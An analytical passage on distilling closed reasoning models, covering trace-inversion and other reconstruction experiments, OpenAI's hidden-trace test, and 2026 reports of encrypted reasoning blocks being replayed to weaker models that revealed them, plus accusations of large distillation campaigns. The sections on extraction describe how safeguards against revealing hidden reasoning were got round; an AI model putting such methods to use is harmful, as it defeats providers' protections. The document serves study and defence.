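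Hong and colleagues also compared the criteria with log-probabilities, using an open teacher that could supply both. Averaged over four mathematics contests, the results were:

| Student learned from | Needs log-probabilities | Score | Share of gap to teacher closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No | 15.6% | 0% |
| Teacher's solutions | No | 17.3% | 4% |
| Teacher's log-probabilities for student solutions | Yes | 32.8% | 42% |
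| Teacher's criteria and verdicts | No | 45.9% | 74% |

In this setting, hiding log-probabilities would greatly hurt a distiller who only knew how to train on teacher text, since the share falls from 42% to 4%, but it would not hurt one who used criteria. The student trained on log-probabilities took 15,400 training prompts to reach its best 2024 AIME score, and the student trained with criteria matched that score with 1,600. But training with criteria required several calls to the teacher for each prompt, because the teacher wrote four solutions and a list of criteria and then judged eight student solutions.

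Log-probabilities may have done worse here because they reward resemblance to the teacher rather than correctness. Hong and colleagues took a fixed set of student solutions and calculated how often a correct one would outscore a wrong one. The figure was 90% for the criteria but 35% for the teacher's log-probabilities, which is worse than chance and means the teacher tended to assign higher probability to wrong solutions than to correct ones. This result covers one teacher, one student and one kind of problem, and Thinking Machines' results show that log-probabilities can work well for mathematics.

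Much of the benefit came from the teacher's judgement rather than its solutions. In the GPT-5.2-chat experiment, the student reached 62.5% on the 2024 AIME when the teacher gave each solution only an overall score, and 60.8% when the criteria came from the problem alone. A developer might get part of this gain without any teacher, because a program can check the answers to contest problems. The main results don't test this, since they don't include a student rewarded only for correct answers. For tasks without checkable answers, the distiller needs a capable judge, and hiding log-probabilities doesn't stop the teacher from serving as one.

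## Experiments that train students on full reasoning, summaries and answers

Hiding a reasoning trace removes text that a distiller could train on directly. To measure how much this matters, researchers train identical students on different versions of a teacher's output and compare their test scores. Some students get only answers, some also get summaries, and others get full traces. An attacker can also have another model write a new trace to fit each answer, so several experiments test these reconstructed traces too.

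The results seem to conflict. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found that students can learn much of the same material from reconstructed traces as from real ones, while OpenAI found that students trained on its hidden traces usually outscored students trained on summaries.

### How trace inversion works

Zhang and colleagues' method, trace inversion, has three stages. In the first, the attacker collects traces and answers from a surrogate, an open reasoning model that shows its full reasoning. The attacker summarises each trace in the style of the closed model's summaries, then trains an inversion model to predict the trace, token by token, from the question, the summary and the answer.

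In the second stage, the attacker sends different questions to the closed model and saves its answers and summaries. For each question, the inversion model writes a trace that could have led to the closed model's answer. In the third stage, the student trains on these traces, each followed by the answer.

GPT-5.4 mini's summary for the vector question in the section on developers' documents contained no calculations. The inversion model turned it into a long first-person trace that starts from the fact that parallel vectors are multiples of each other, sets up equations, reaches *k* = −1/3 and then looks for other solutions. The inversion model had the answer from the start, so the doubts in this trace imitate how reasoning models write and may not resemble anything in GPT-5.4 mini's hidden trace.

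Some developers have tried to make visible traces bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), for example, does this by changing how the teacher picks tokens. Such methods don't stop trace inversion, because it never uses the closed model's trace.

The researchers drew two separate sets of 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts-114k, one for the surrogate and one for the teacher. They tried two surrogates, DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of it with 1.5 billion parameters that they call R1-Weak. The inversion model started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The students were another copy of that model ("Qwen") and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ("Llama").

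Three tests measured what the students had learned. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench runs a model's programs to see if they work.

The inversion model needs to be trained. Before training, Qwen wrote traces of about 1,000 tokens when asked to reconstruct the reasoning behind R1's answers, compared with 6,131 in R1's real traces. After training on R1-Weak's traces, it wrote about 5,000. Its overlap with the real traces rose from 35 to 53, on a scale where 100 means the same tokens in the same numbers. Two solutions to the same problem share many tokens anyway, so the students' scores are better evidence of whether the reconstruction works.

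### Results with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher

R1 shows its traces, so the researchers could treat them as hidden and later compare reconstructed traces with the real ones. Qwen's scores with R1-Weak as the surrogate were:

| Qwen trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
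| R1-Weak's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Traces reconstructed without summaries | 66.4% | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| Traces reconstructed with summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% | 30.9% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training Qwen on R1's answers alone made it worse, and adding summaries recovered only a little of the lost performance. On MATH500, even the real reasoning traces hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developer had already optimised the model for that test.

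JEEBench is more informative, because R1's real traces raised Qwen's score there by 15.4 points. Reconstructed traces raised it by 8.0 points, but by only 1.4 points when they were reconstructed without the summaries. So the summaries were useful to an attacker with a weak surrogate, even though training on them directly didn't help. Llama shows a similar pattern on MATH500, where real traces raised its score from 42.1% to 59.6% and reconstructed ones raised it to 50.2%.

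Training Qwen on R1-Weak's traces harmed it, but the same traces were useful for training the inversion model. A weak model's traces often end in wrong answers, and a student that copies them learns the mistakes. The inversion model can learn from these traces how to lay out a long solution, then take the correct result from R1's answer.

When R1 was the surrogate, students trained on reconstructed traces sometimes scored higher than those trained on R1's own. On MATH500, Qwen scored 74.4% with reconstructed traces and 72.2% with the originals. The researchers attribute this to dead ends in R1's traces, whereas an inversion model that already has the answer tends to write a more direct solution. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance in a test of 500 questions. An attacker who could use R1 as the surrogate would already have its traces and would not need trace inversion.

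### Results with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher

The second teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, really does hide its traces. Here the best inversion model had trained on R1's traces.

| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
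| Reconstructed traces, R1-Weak as surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 16.6% |
| R1's open traces, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Comparing the 19.8% score for answers and summaries with the 76.0% score for reconstructed traces exaggerates the benefit of reconstruction. Qwen scored 71.2% before any of this training, so training on answers and summaries damaged skills it already had. Summaries don't always cause such a large drop, since training on R1's answers with imitation summaries of the same style lowered Qwen's score only to 63.0%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop to 19.8%. A distiller who saw it would probably change the training method or stop using the summaries.

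Training on reconstructed traces raised Qwen's original scores by 4.8 points on MATH500 and 15.4 on JEEBench. Most of the JEEBench gain remained without summaries, unlike in the experiment with R1-Weak. Withholding summaries would therefore have done little to stop an attacker with a strong surrogate.

### Where the skill came from

The last row of the table weakens the claim that training these students amounted to stealing GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. Students trained on R1's open traces did about as well without learning anything from GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench with either set of traces. On MATH500, Qwen scored 3.8 points higher with the reconstructed traces, while Llama scored 7.2 points higher with R1's. Since R1's traces are public, a distiller could have had most of these gains without querying OpenAI's model.

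R1 also performs about as well as GPT-5.4 mini, scoring 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench, compared with 91.4% and 85.1%. The inversion model learned to write in the style of R1, which could already solve these problems, so the reconstructed traces may come more from R1 than from GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1's own traces can work as well as the reconstructed ones here, or better. They expect inversion to be most useful when the closed model is much stronger than any surrogate the attacker has.

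R1-Weak comes closer to that case. Qwen scored 19.7% on JEEBench after training on R1-Weak's own traces and 31.6% after training on traces that R1-Weak helped reconstruct from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs, so GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries clearly contributed something. But the higher score is only 3.3 points above Qwen's original one. R1-Weak also outscored this student on all three tests (32.6% to 31.6% on JEEBench, 81.4% to 73.2% on MATH500 and 27.6% to 25.6% on LiveCodeBench), so the attacker would have ended up with a larger model that did slightly worse than the one they started with.

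The same attack worked better with R1 as the teacher. Qwen then outscored R1-Weak on JEEBench (36.3% to 32.6%) and LiveCodeBench (30.9% to 27.6%). This is the study's best evidence that a student can use a stronger teacher's answers and summaries to learn skills the surrogate couldn't have taught it. However, the summaries in this experiment had the same style as those in the inversion model's training data, whereas an attacker can only approximate a real provider's summaries.

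### Cost and number of queries

Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, or about 1.7 cents per query. This doesn't include the surrogate's traces or the computing needed to train the inversion model and the student. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small, cheap model, and each reply from a leading model on longer tasks would cost more.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-5.4 mini with different numbers of queries, using R1 as the surrogate and Qwen as the student:

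| Queries | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| 5,000 | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 77.6% | 43.7% |
| 15,000 | 80.8% | 44.5% |

The researchers report a MATH500 score of 77.6% for 10,000 queries when they describe this curve, but 76.0% in their main results. They don't explain the difference, which is small enough to be due to chance.

With 5,000 queries, Qwen did worse on MATH500 than it had with no training. The next 5,000 added 10.6 points on MATH500 and 4.9 on JEEBench, and the last 5,000 added 3.2 on MATH500 and 0.8 on JEEBench. More data may therefore help less as the total grows, at least on JEEBench. The study doesn't report how scores change with the number of queries for students trained on real traces, so we can't tell from it how many more queries an attacker needs when the traces are hidden.

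### Weak results in programming

Trace inversion did little to improve programming performance. Llama solved 13.1% of LiveCodeBench problems before training, and every version of the training lowered its score. Training on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs reduced the score to about 10%. Qwen scored 28.9% both before and after training on the reconstructed traces, and its score fell slightly as the number of queries rose.

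This doesn't show that hiding traces protects programming skills, because these students learned little programming from any kind of trace. Even R1's real traces raised Qwen only from 28.9% to 33.2% and lowered Llama to 9.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reconstructed traces follow a mathematical style of reasoning and don't match the format LiveCodeBench requires.

The traces hurt performance on some programming tasks. Llama's score on HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, rose from 20.7% to 51.2% when its training data included only answers for programming questions but kept reconstructed traces for other subjects. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. This may be because LiveCodeBench's problems are longer and have many constraints, so they benefit from written reasoning that short functions don't need.

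### Reconstruction from answers alone

In autumn 2026, two groups tried to rebuild reasoning traces without summaries. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes FOPL, which trains one reconstruction model for use on any teacher.

A model that writes a trace for a known answer can take a shortcut. For the divisor problem, it could write "21 divides both numbers, so the answer is 21", which fits the answer but doesn't teach a student how to find 21. Shen and colleagues cite a finding by Lee and colleagues that instructing a model to justify a given answer can produce traces that make distillation worse.

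FOPL trains against such traces. Open models from four families (DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen) first answer the same questions and show their traces. Other models then write substitute traces after seeing only the question and the answer. The reconstruction model trains on pairs of real and substitute traces, and learns to give the real one a higher probability. For each pair, training minimises:

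loss = −log σ(0.1 × (change for real trace − change for substitute))

Each "change" is how much training has raised the log-probability of that trace, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the real trace's log-probability by 6 and lowers the substitute's by 4, the difference is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

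The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small model without training in following instructions. It trained on 5,000 examples in which the questions and DeepSeek's answers stayed the same and only the traces differed:

| Traces in the training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Trace inversion without summaries | 28.5% | 17.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% |
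| Substitutes written by DeepSeek | 45.9% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| FOPL reconstructions | 57.9% | 33.2% | 19.2% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek's real traces | 49.3% | 23.0% | 16.7% | 56.9% |

GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science and OpenBookQA tests elementary science. Across four teachers, FOPL's traces beat the real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. One teacher, MiMo, came from a model family that FOPL had never trained on.

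Much of the improvement over the untrained model probably comes from learning to give an answer in the expected form. GPQA and OpenBookQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The untrained model scored 0.2%, so it hardly ever gave a usable answer. Even the best student did worse than guessing on GPQA.

A better test compares FOPL with training on the same answers without traces, since both teach the student how to present an answer. With the closed model GPT-5.6-Luna as the teacher, training with FOPL's traces raised students' scores by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500 over training on final responses alone. These gains are smaller, but they come from a teacher that hides its reasoning. The study doesn't show whether the student learned anything from GPT-5.6-Luna that it couldn't have learned from an open model, and small open models score far higher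 on these tests than the student did.

Trace inversion performed much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the students were about five times as large and already followed instructions. Shen and colleagues also used a different inversion model, so their comparison shows which method worked better in one setup and doesn't contradict the earlier results.

FOPL needed little data for mathematics. With 1,250 examples instead of 5,000, the student's GSM8K score fell only from 57.9% to 51.6%, but its OpenBookQA score fell from 50.3% to 29.6%. Each score comes from a single training run with one answer per question, so small differences mean little.

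Shen and colleagues also tested whether an answer reveals something about the hidden trace. They reconstructed two traces for the same problem, one from the teacher's own answer and one from another model's answer with the same result. A judge model then chose which was more like the teacher's real trace. It chose the one based on the teacher's own answer 57% to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The wording of an answer therefore reveals a little about the reasoning, but the student's gains don't depend on recovering the original trace.

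In a small experiment that bears on the developers' safety argument, students gained mathematical skill but not much caution, especially when trained on reconstructed traces. A classifier judged that 6.9% of the untrained student's replies to harmful requests were safe. Training on FOPL's reconstructed traces raised this share to 9.1% and the GSM8K score by 31 points. Training on DeepSeek's real traces raised the share to 16.0% and the score by 22 points.

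Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, built a tool that reconstructs reasoning without training a model to do so. It sends each question to a closed model with a prompt that encourages a detailed answer, then asks a second model, DeepSeek by default, to write the reasoning in the first person. The second model must cover a fixed sequence of stages, from identifying the task to checking the result, and must not give the answer partway through. If the reasoning is shorter than the closed model's answer, the tool asks for a longer version. A third model removes remarks about the instructions.

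The researchers turned to this approach after three methods for extracting real traces returned nothing from Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard chat interface. They report traces for that model, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, but they validated the tool on a single MATH-500 problem and didn't measure what students learn from its output. RECAST shows that an attacker can produce such data easily, which matters because small, carefully chosen sets of real traces such as s1 and LIMO have produced strong reasoning models. The closest evidence on how well students learn from such traces is the row for DeepSeek's substitutes in the table above, where similar traces worked about as well as real ones in mathematics.

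### OpenAI's test with hidden traces

Academic researchers can't normally train on a closed model's real traces, but OpenAI can. It published the results of such an experiment in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 日本時事新聞, the teacher was an "Astra-class" model that carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two copies of the same student then trained on its work, one with the reasoning summaries that customers see and the other with the full traces.

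OpenAI then gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as web browsers. The reasoning budget in the table is a weighted count of the tokens the student could produce.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reasoning budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
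|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, the student trained on full traces scored 9.8 points higher on ExploitBench and 7.8 points higher on SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that full traces can teach skills beyond the original tasks, even if those tasks were authorised work, and that protecting the traces limits this transfer.

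With the small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench than the one trained on full traces. This is likely because a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, which wastes tokens if it has to stop early. The larger budget raised the full-trace student's score by 22.4 points and the summary student's by only 8.2. If this explanation is right, one thing the full-trace student learned from the hidden traces was how to keep a long investigation going.

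Summaries were still useful. The student trained on them improved from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro with reinforcement learning, a much bigger change than the final gap between the students. Some of that 30.6% may have nothing to do with the teacher, and the score of a student trained only with reinforcement learning would help show how much.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without those traces. However, OpenAI did publish the result that went against that interest, and it plans to test other students and training methods. The comparison also omits the attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed. OpenAI's student trained on the unmodified summaries, but a competent distiller might first use them to reconstruct traces.

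### Training that continues after distillation

A distiller can keep improving a student after using all of the teacher's data. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test defences too early, immediately after the student has trained on the teacher's output. Some defences that looked effective at that point failed after the student went through reinforcement learning.

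Researchers found that simple attacks using data that current interfaces readily provide improved students' reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough for an attacker to reconstruct even approximate traces.

Reinforcement learning can have this effect because it trains the student on its own attempts. The student must solve some problems before it can earn any reward, and training on approximate traces may be enough to get it that far. The rewards then strengthen whatever reasoning leads to correct answers, so details missing from the reconstructed traces matter less. This method requires tasks with checkable answers.

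OpenAI's students also had reinforcement learning, but a gap remained. It narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro and widened from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench. The reinforcement learning was light, so a longer round might have closed the gap. But a longer round could also preserve the lead if the full traces taught the student strategies that it would rarely find by itself.

### When the real trace is hard to learn from

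A leading model's real trace may not be the best text for teaching a weaker student. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a tool request, one of the extraction methods in the next section, to obtain reasoning from closed models, then compared the traces. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest ones. When the researchers divided each model's reasoning on competition mathematics into separate thoughts, Astra's traces had a median of 27 thoughts, compared with 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96 for Claude Opus 4.8.

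Astra also leaves out routine steps. At one point in an algebra problem, Claude Opus 4.8 subtracted one equation from another, collected the terms, factored them and cancelled a common factor, writing a line for each step. Astra wrote only the factored equation, (*b* − *c*)(*a* + *b* + *c* − 3) = 0, and its result.

To see whether other models could use these traces, Luo and colleagues removed the final answer from each one and put the rest in the prompt of a second model, which had to answer at once with its own reasoning switched off. Every model they tried did nearly as well with traces from Sol and Opus as Sol and Opus had done themselves. Strong models also lost little accuracy with Astra's traces, but weaker ones lost more, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. They sometimes gave a wrong answer even when the right one appeared in the middle of the trace.

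The weaker models still did much better with Astra's traces than with no help. Factors other than model strength also mattered, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash made better use of the traces than GPT-5.4 Nano, although the two score similarly when they reason on their own.

The models in this experiment read the traces but did not train on them. A student that trains on thousands of terse traces might learn to fill in the missing steps, and OpenAI's student did benefit from the traces of an Astra-class teacher. Luo and colleagues predict that writing out the omitted steps would restore most of a terse trace's value to weak models and make little difference to strong ones. If so, a distiller with a small student might get more from a long reconstruction than from the original. That could help explain why reconstructed traces beat real ones in some of the experiments above, although the teachers in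 those experiments were not known for being terse.

### How the results fit together

OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues both found that summaries are a poor substitute for full traces when a student trains on them directly. The apparent conflict comes from the reconstructed traces, which OpenAI's reported comparison doesn't include.

Reconstruction was also easier in the academic experiments because their questions were mostly self-contained problems in mathematics and science, whose answers often include the derivation, as in the vector example. In a long security task, the final result may be a short piece of working code that shows none of the many ideas the model tried and rejected. An inversion model would have to invent that search, and training on an invented search may not teach a student how to conduct a real one.

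The inversion model also needs a surrogate that can show it good reasoning. Open models already write good traces for school and competition mathematics, so hiding a closed model's reasoning there protects very little that a distiller can't find elsewhere. No such surrogate exists for skills that only the leading closed models have. The weak results with R1-Weak suggest that reconstruction suffers in that case, which is also where a developer has the most to protect. As open models improve, fewer skills will be exclusive to closed models.

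Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning could make up for a poor reconstruction, at least for tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI could test this directly by adding to its experiment a third student trained on traces reconstructed from the same summaries, and continuing the reinforcement learning until all three students stopped improving.

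## Reports of hidden reasoning being extracted from deployed models

During 2026, outsiders sometimes obtained hidden reasoning traces from deployed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all sending customers the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the encryption protected it less well than it appeared to.

### Why customers store reasoning they can't read

A model working on a long task often needs its earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent reasons for 5,000 tokens about why a program crashes, then asks the customer's software to run a test. If the provider deleted that reasoning while the test ran, the agent would have to redo it before using the result.

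All three companies have the customer's software store the encrypted reasoning trace and return it with the next request, instead of keeping it on their own servers. Panfilov and colleagues call this design stateless because each request contains everything the provider needs to continue.

The blocks use authenticated encryption. Customers can't read the text because only the provider has the key. They also can't change it unnoticed, because each block includes a tag, a short code that the provider calculates from the encrypted text and the key. If a customer altered the block for the divisor problem to try to change the remainder from 147 to 148, the tag would no longer match, and the server could reject the request.

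A valid tag proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block belongs in the conversation where it appears. Encryption keeps the block secret only until it returns to the provider's server, which decrypts it so that a model can read it. After that, the text stays hidden only if the model refuses to repeat it or a filter blocks the reply.

### Binding a block to its context

A provider can limit where a block works by calculating its tag from the customer's account number, the model's name and a hash of the earlier messages, as well as the encrypted text. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any message changes. When the block comes back, the server recalculates the tag using the new request's details. If any of them differ, the tags don't match and the server won't decrypt the block.

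Suppose Alice asks a model the divisor question, and Bob gets hold of her block. Without binding, Bob can send it to another model in a conversation about poetry, and the server will decrypt it. Binding the block to Alice's account stops Bob. Binding it to the conversation also stops Alice from moving it to another conversation, and binding it to the model stops her from sending it to a different model.

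Each kind of binding also gets in the way of ordinary customers:

| Provider binds the block to | Misuse this stops | Ordinary use that loses the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | Reading a stranger's block | Moving a saved conversation to another account |
| One conversation | Reusing the block elsewhere, or after rewriting earlier messages | Trimming old messages to save tokens |
| One model | Giving the block to a model with weaker safeguards | Switching models partway through a task |

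Panfilov and colleagues think providers left their reasoning blocks portable between models partly to support uses such as automatically moving a conversation to another model without losing the reasoning so far. Some blocks already had a header naming the model that produced them, but the header doesn't prevent their use with another model unless the server rejects requests that don't match it.

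### What researchers found at three providers

Panfilov and colleagues tested the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in July 2026. None of the three companies tied its encrypted reasoning blocks to a single customer or conversation, and many blocks also worked with models other than the one that produced them. The companies had not published how their encryption worked, but the blocks behaved as if each company encrypted all its blocks with a single key. Green had previously shown that customers could reuse blocks out of order or in other conversations.

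The researchers recovered readable text from all three companies' encrypted blocks without breaking the encryption. They had the provider's own server decrypt a block for a model that was more likely to reveal its contents. Providers train their leading models to refuse to reveal reasoning, but their cheaper models often have fewer of these safeguards, so hidden reasoning was only as safe as the least protected model that could read it.

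Claude Fable 5 was an exception because other Claude models did not respond to its reasoning blocks. This suggests that Anthropic was already binding some reasoning to one model.

The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared lengths. For most of the 120 programming problems they checked, the number of tokens in the recovered text was close to the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported, but a loose paraphrase could also have about the right length. Better evidence comes from logs that developers had posted publicly, where the recovered reasoning contained access keys and passwords, because a model could hardly have guessed a long random key.

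### Repairs and what they cost

The researchers disclosed the weakness to the providers and proposed fixes. By 30 September, OpenAI had fixed a bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also binds each block to its conversation.

O'Shei explains that when a customer edits an earlier message in OpenAI's design, the interface drops only the reasoning that came after that message. In a conversation of 20 turns, a change to the third would remove the reasoning from every later turn but leave the visible answers. The model would then have to continue from those answers or reason again, and the customer would pay for the new reasoning. This could affect many agents, because their software often shortens old tool results to make room for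 new ones.

许 describes several restrictions that Anthropic combined. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning blocks. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the ban on editing earlier messages applies only to API accounts created after 31 August 2026, so a distiller with older accounts could still edit them there. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to rewrite their software.

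It is unclear whether Google has made a similar fix. OpenAI said in September that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information through the Frontier Model Forum.

A provider could also store the traces itself and give the customer only a reference number. The text would take up little space, since a billion traces as long as DeepSeek-R1's average of 6,131 tokens would fill around 25 terabytes at about four bytes per token. The harder problems are giving every server fast access to the right trace and keeping text that may contain a customer's private information.

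Storage would not remove the need for binding, either. If the server accepted a reference number from anyone, Bob could use Alice's number just as he used her block. The server would still have to check the account, the conversation and the model.

None of these repairs stops users from asking a model to reveal its reasoning in the conversation that produced it, because the model needs to read it there. Both companies therefore also check what their models write. OpenAI scans the text its models pass to outside tools, where a user could otherwise collect the reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, including requests for the reasoning in a disguised form. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests.

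### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February

Several companies have reported large-scale attempts to collect their models' reasoning. These are case reports by the targeted companies, which choose what to publish and usually keep the underlying records private.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

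| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence specific to this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers that avoid censored topics | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use and vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

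Only part of this traffic involved reasoning traces. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a reconstruction similar to those in the previous section, except that the teacher model writes it. Because Claude already has the answer, its steps may differ from those in its hidden trace. DeepSeek could have obtained this text even if Anthropic had protected every block perfectly.

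Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later, more targeted phase of its campaign. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 3.4 million exchanges belonged to that phase or how much reasoning Moonshot obtained.

MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges and mainly targeted coding and tool use. A distiller can learn much about both from visible output, such as finished code and the commands an agent sends to its tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

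### Google's report and OpenAI's July campaign

Google also reported a campaign in February that used more than 100,000 prompts to target Gemini's reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which cites NBC News, Google called the activity theft of intellectual property and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. That description could fit many groups, and the number of prompts doesn't show how often Gemini revealed anything useful.

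OpenAI's case is more closely connected to the encrypted blocks. OpenAI noticed a low level of suspicious activity on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern of extraction. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another, where they got a model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken the encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. They exploited the same kind of weakness that Panfilov and colleagues studied, and were already doing so before outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI in August.

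Users sent an average of only four matching prompts each over the two busiest days. In the campaigns Anthropic described, the average was nearly 700 exchanges per account, though over a longer period. Four prompts would hardly stand out on a single account, so a limit on each account's requests would have done little to stop the July campaign. The low average could also mean that some of the 4,000 users were not involved in the operation, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

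### Evidence for the accusations and the replies

Anthropic attributes its three cases to particular companies with "high confidence". Besides the evidence in the table above, it cites matching IP addresses and reports from industry partners who saw the same people on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. This kind of evidence could plausibly identify an organisation, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has not published the addresses, metadata or payment records.

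In a disclosure to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to gain access to American models and collect their output. Just Security, a law and policy publication, treats this as corroboration of Anthropic's account. OpenAI's accusation makes organised collection by DeepSeek more likely, but both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and neither company's accusation depends on hidden traces.

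OpenAI has given much less evidence about the July activity. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of it, but published no technical grounds for this. When Johnson asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". Johnson also asked Moonshot for comment, and the article contains no reply.

In a joint advisory published in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies list the extraction of reasoning among the more advanced tactics, and say that MiniMax also collected reasoning. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June of the largest such campaign it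 knew of.

The agencies have access to intelligence that the AI companies lack, but some details in their advisory can't be right. They say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1. DeepSeek later released updated versions of R1, which might explain Claude 3.7, but the other two models came out too late for DeepSeek to have used them by mid-2025. The accusation could still be true, but these errors make the advisory unreliable on exactly which models DeepSeek used and when.

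Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of copying by comparing Claude Opus's reasoning traces with those of Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. In one example, they asked Kimi-K3 about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities and started its reasoning with the opening of Opus 4.8's reasoning. Kimi-K3's answer then began with the same heading as Opus's answer and explained the first two steps in nearly the same words.

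The close match is suggestive, but it could also arise because the two models began from the same text and the steps are standard physics. The matching words also appear in the visible answers, which a distiller could have collected without extracting any hidden reasoning.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The second point is relevant to complaints about distillation in general, but not to complaints about fraudulent accounts or the extraction of hidden text.

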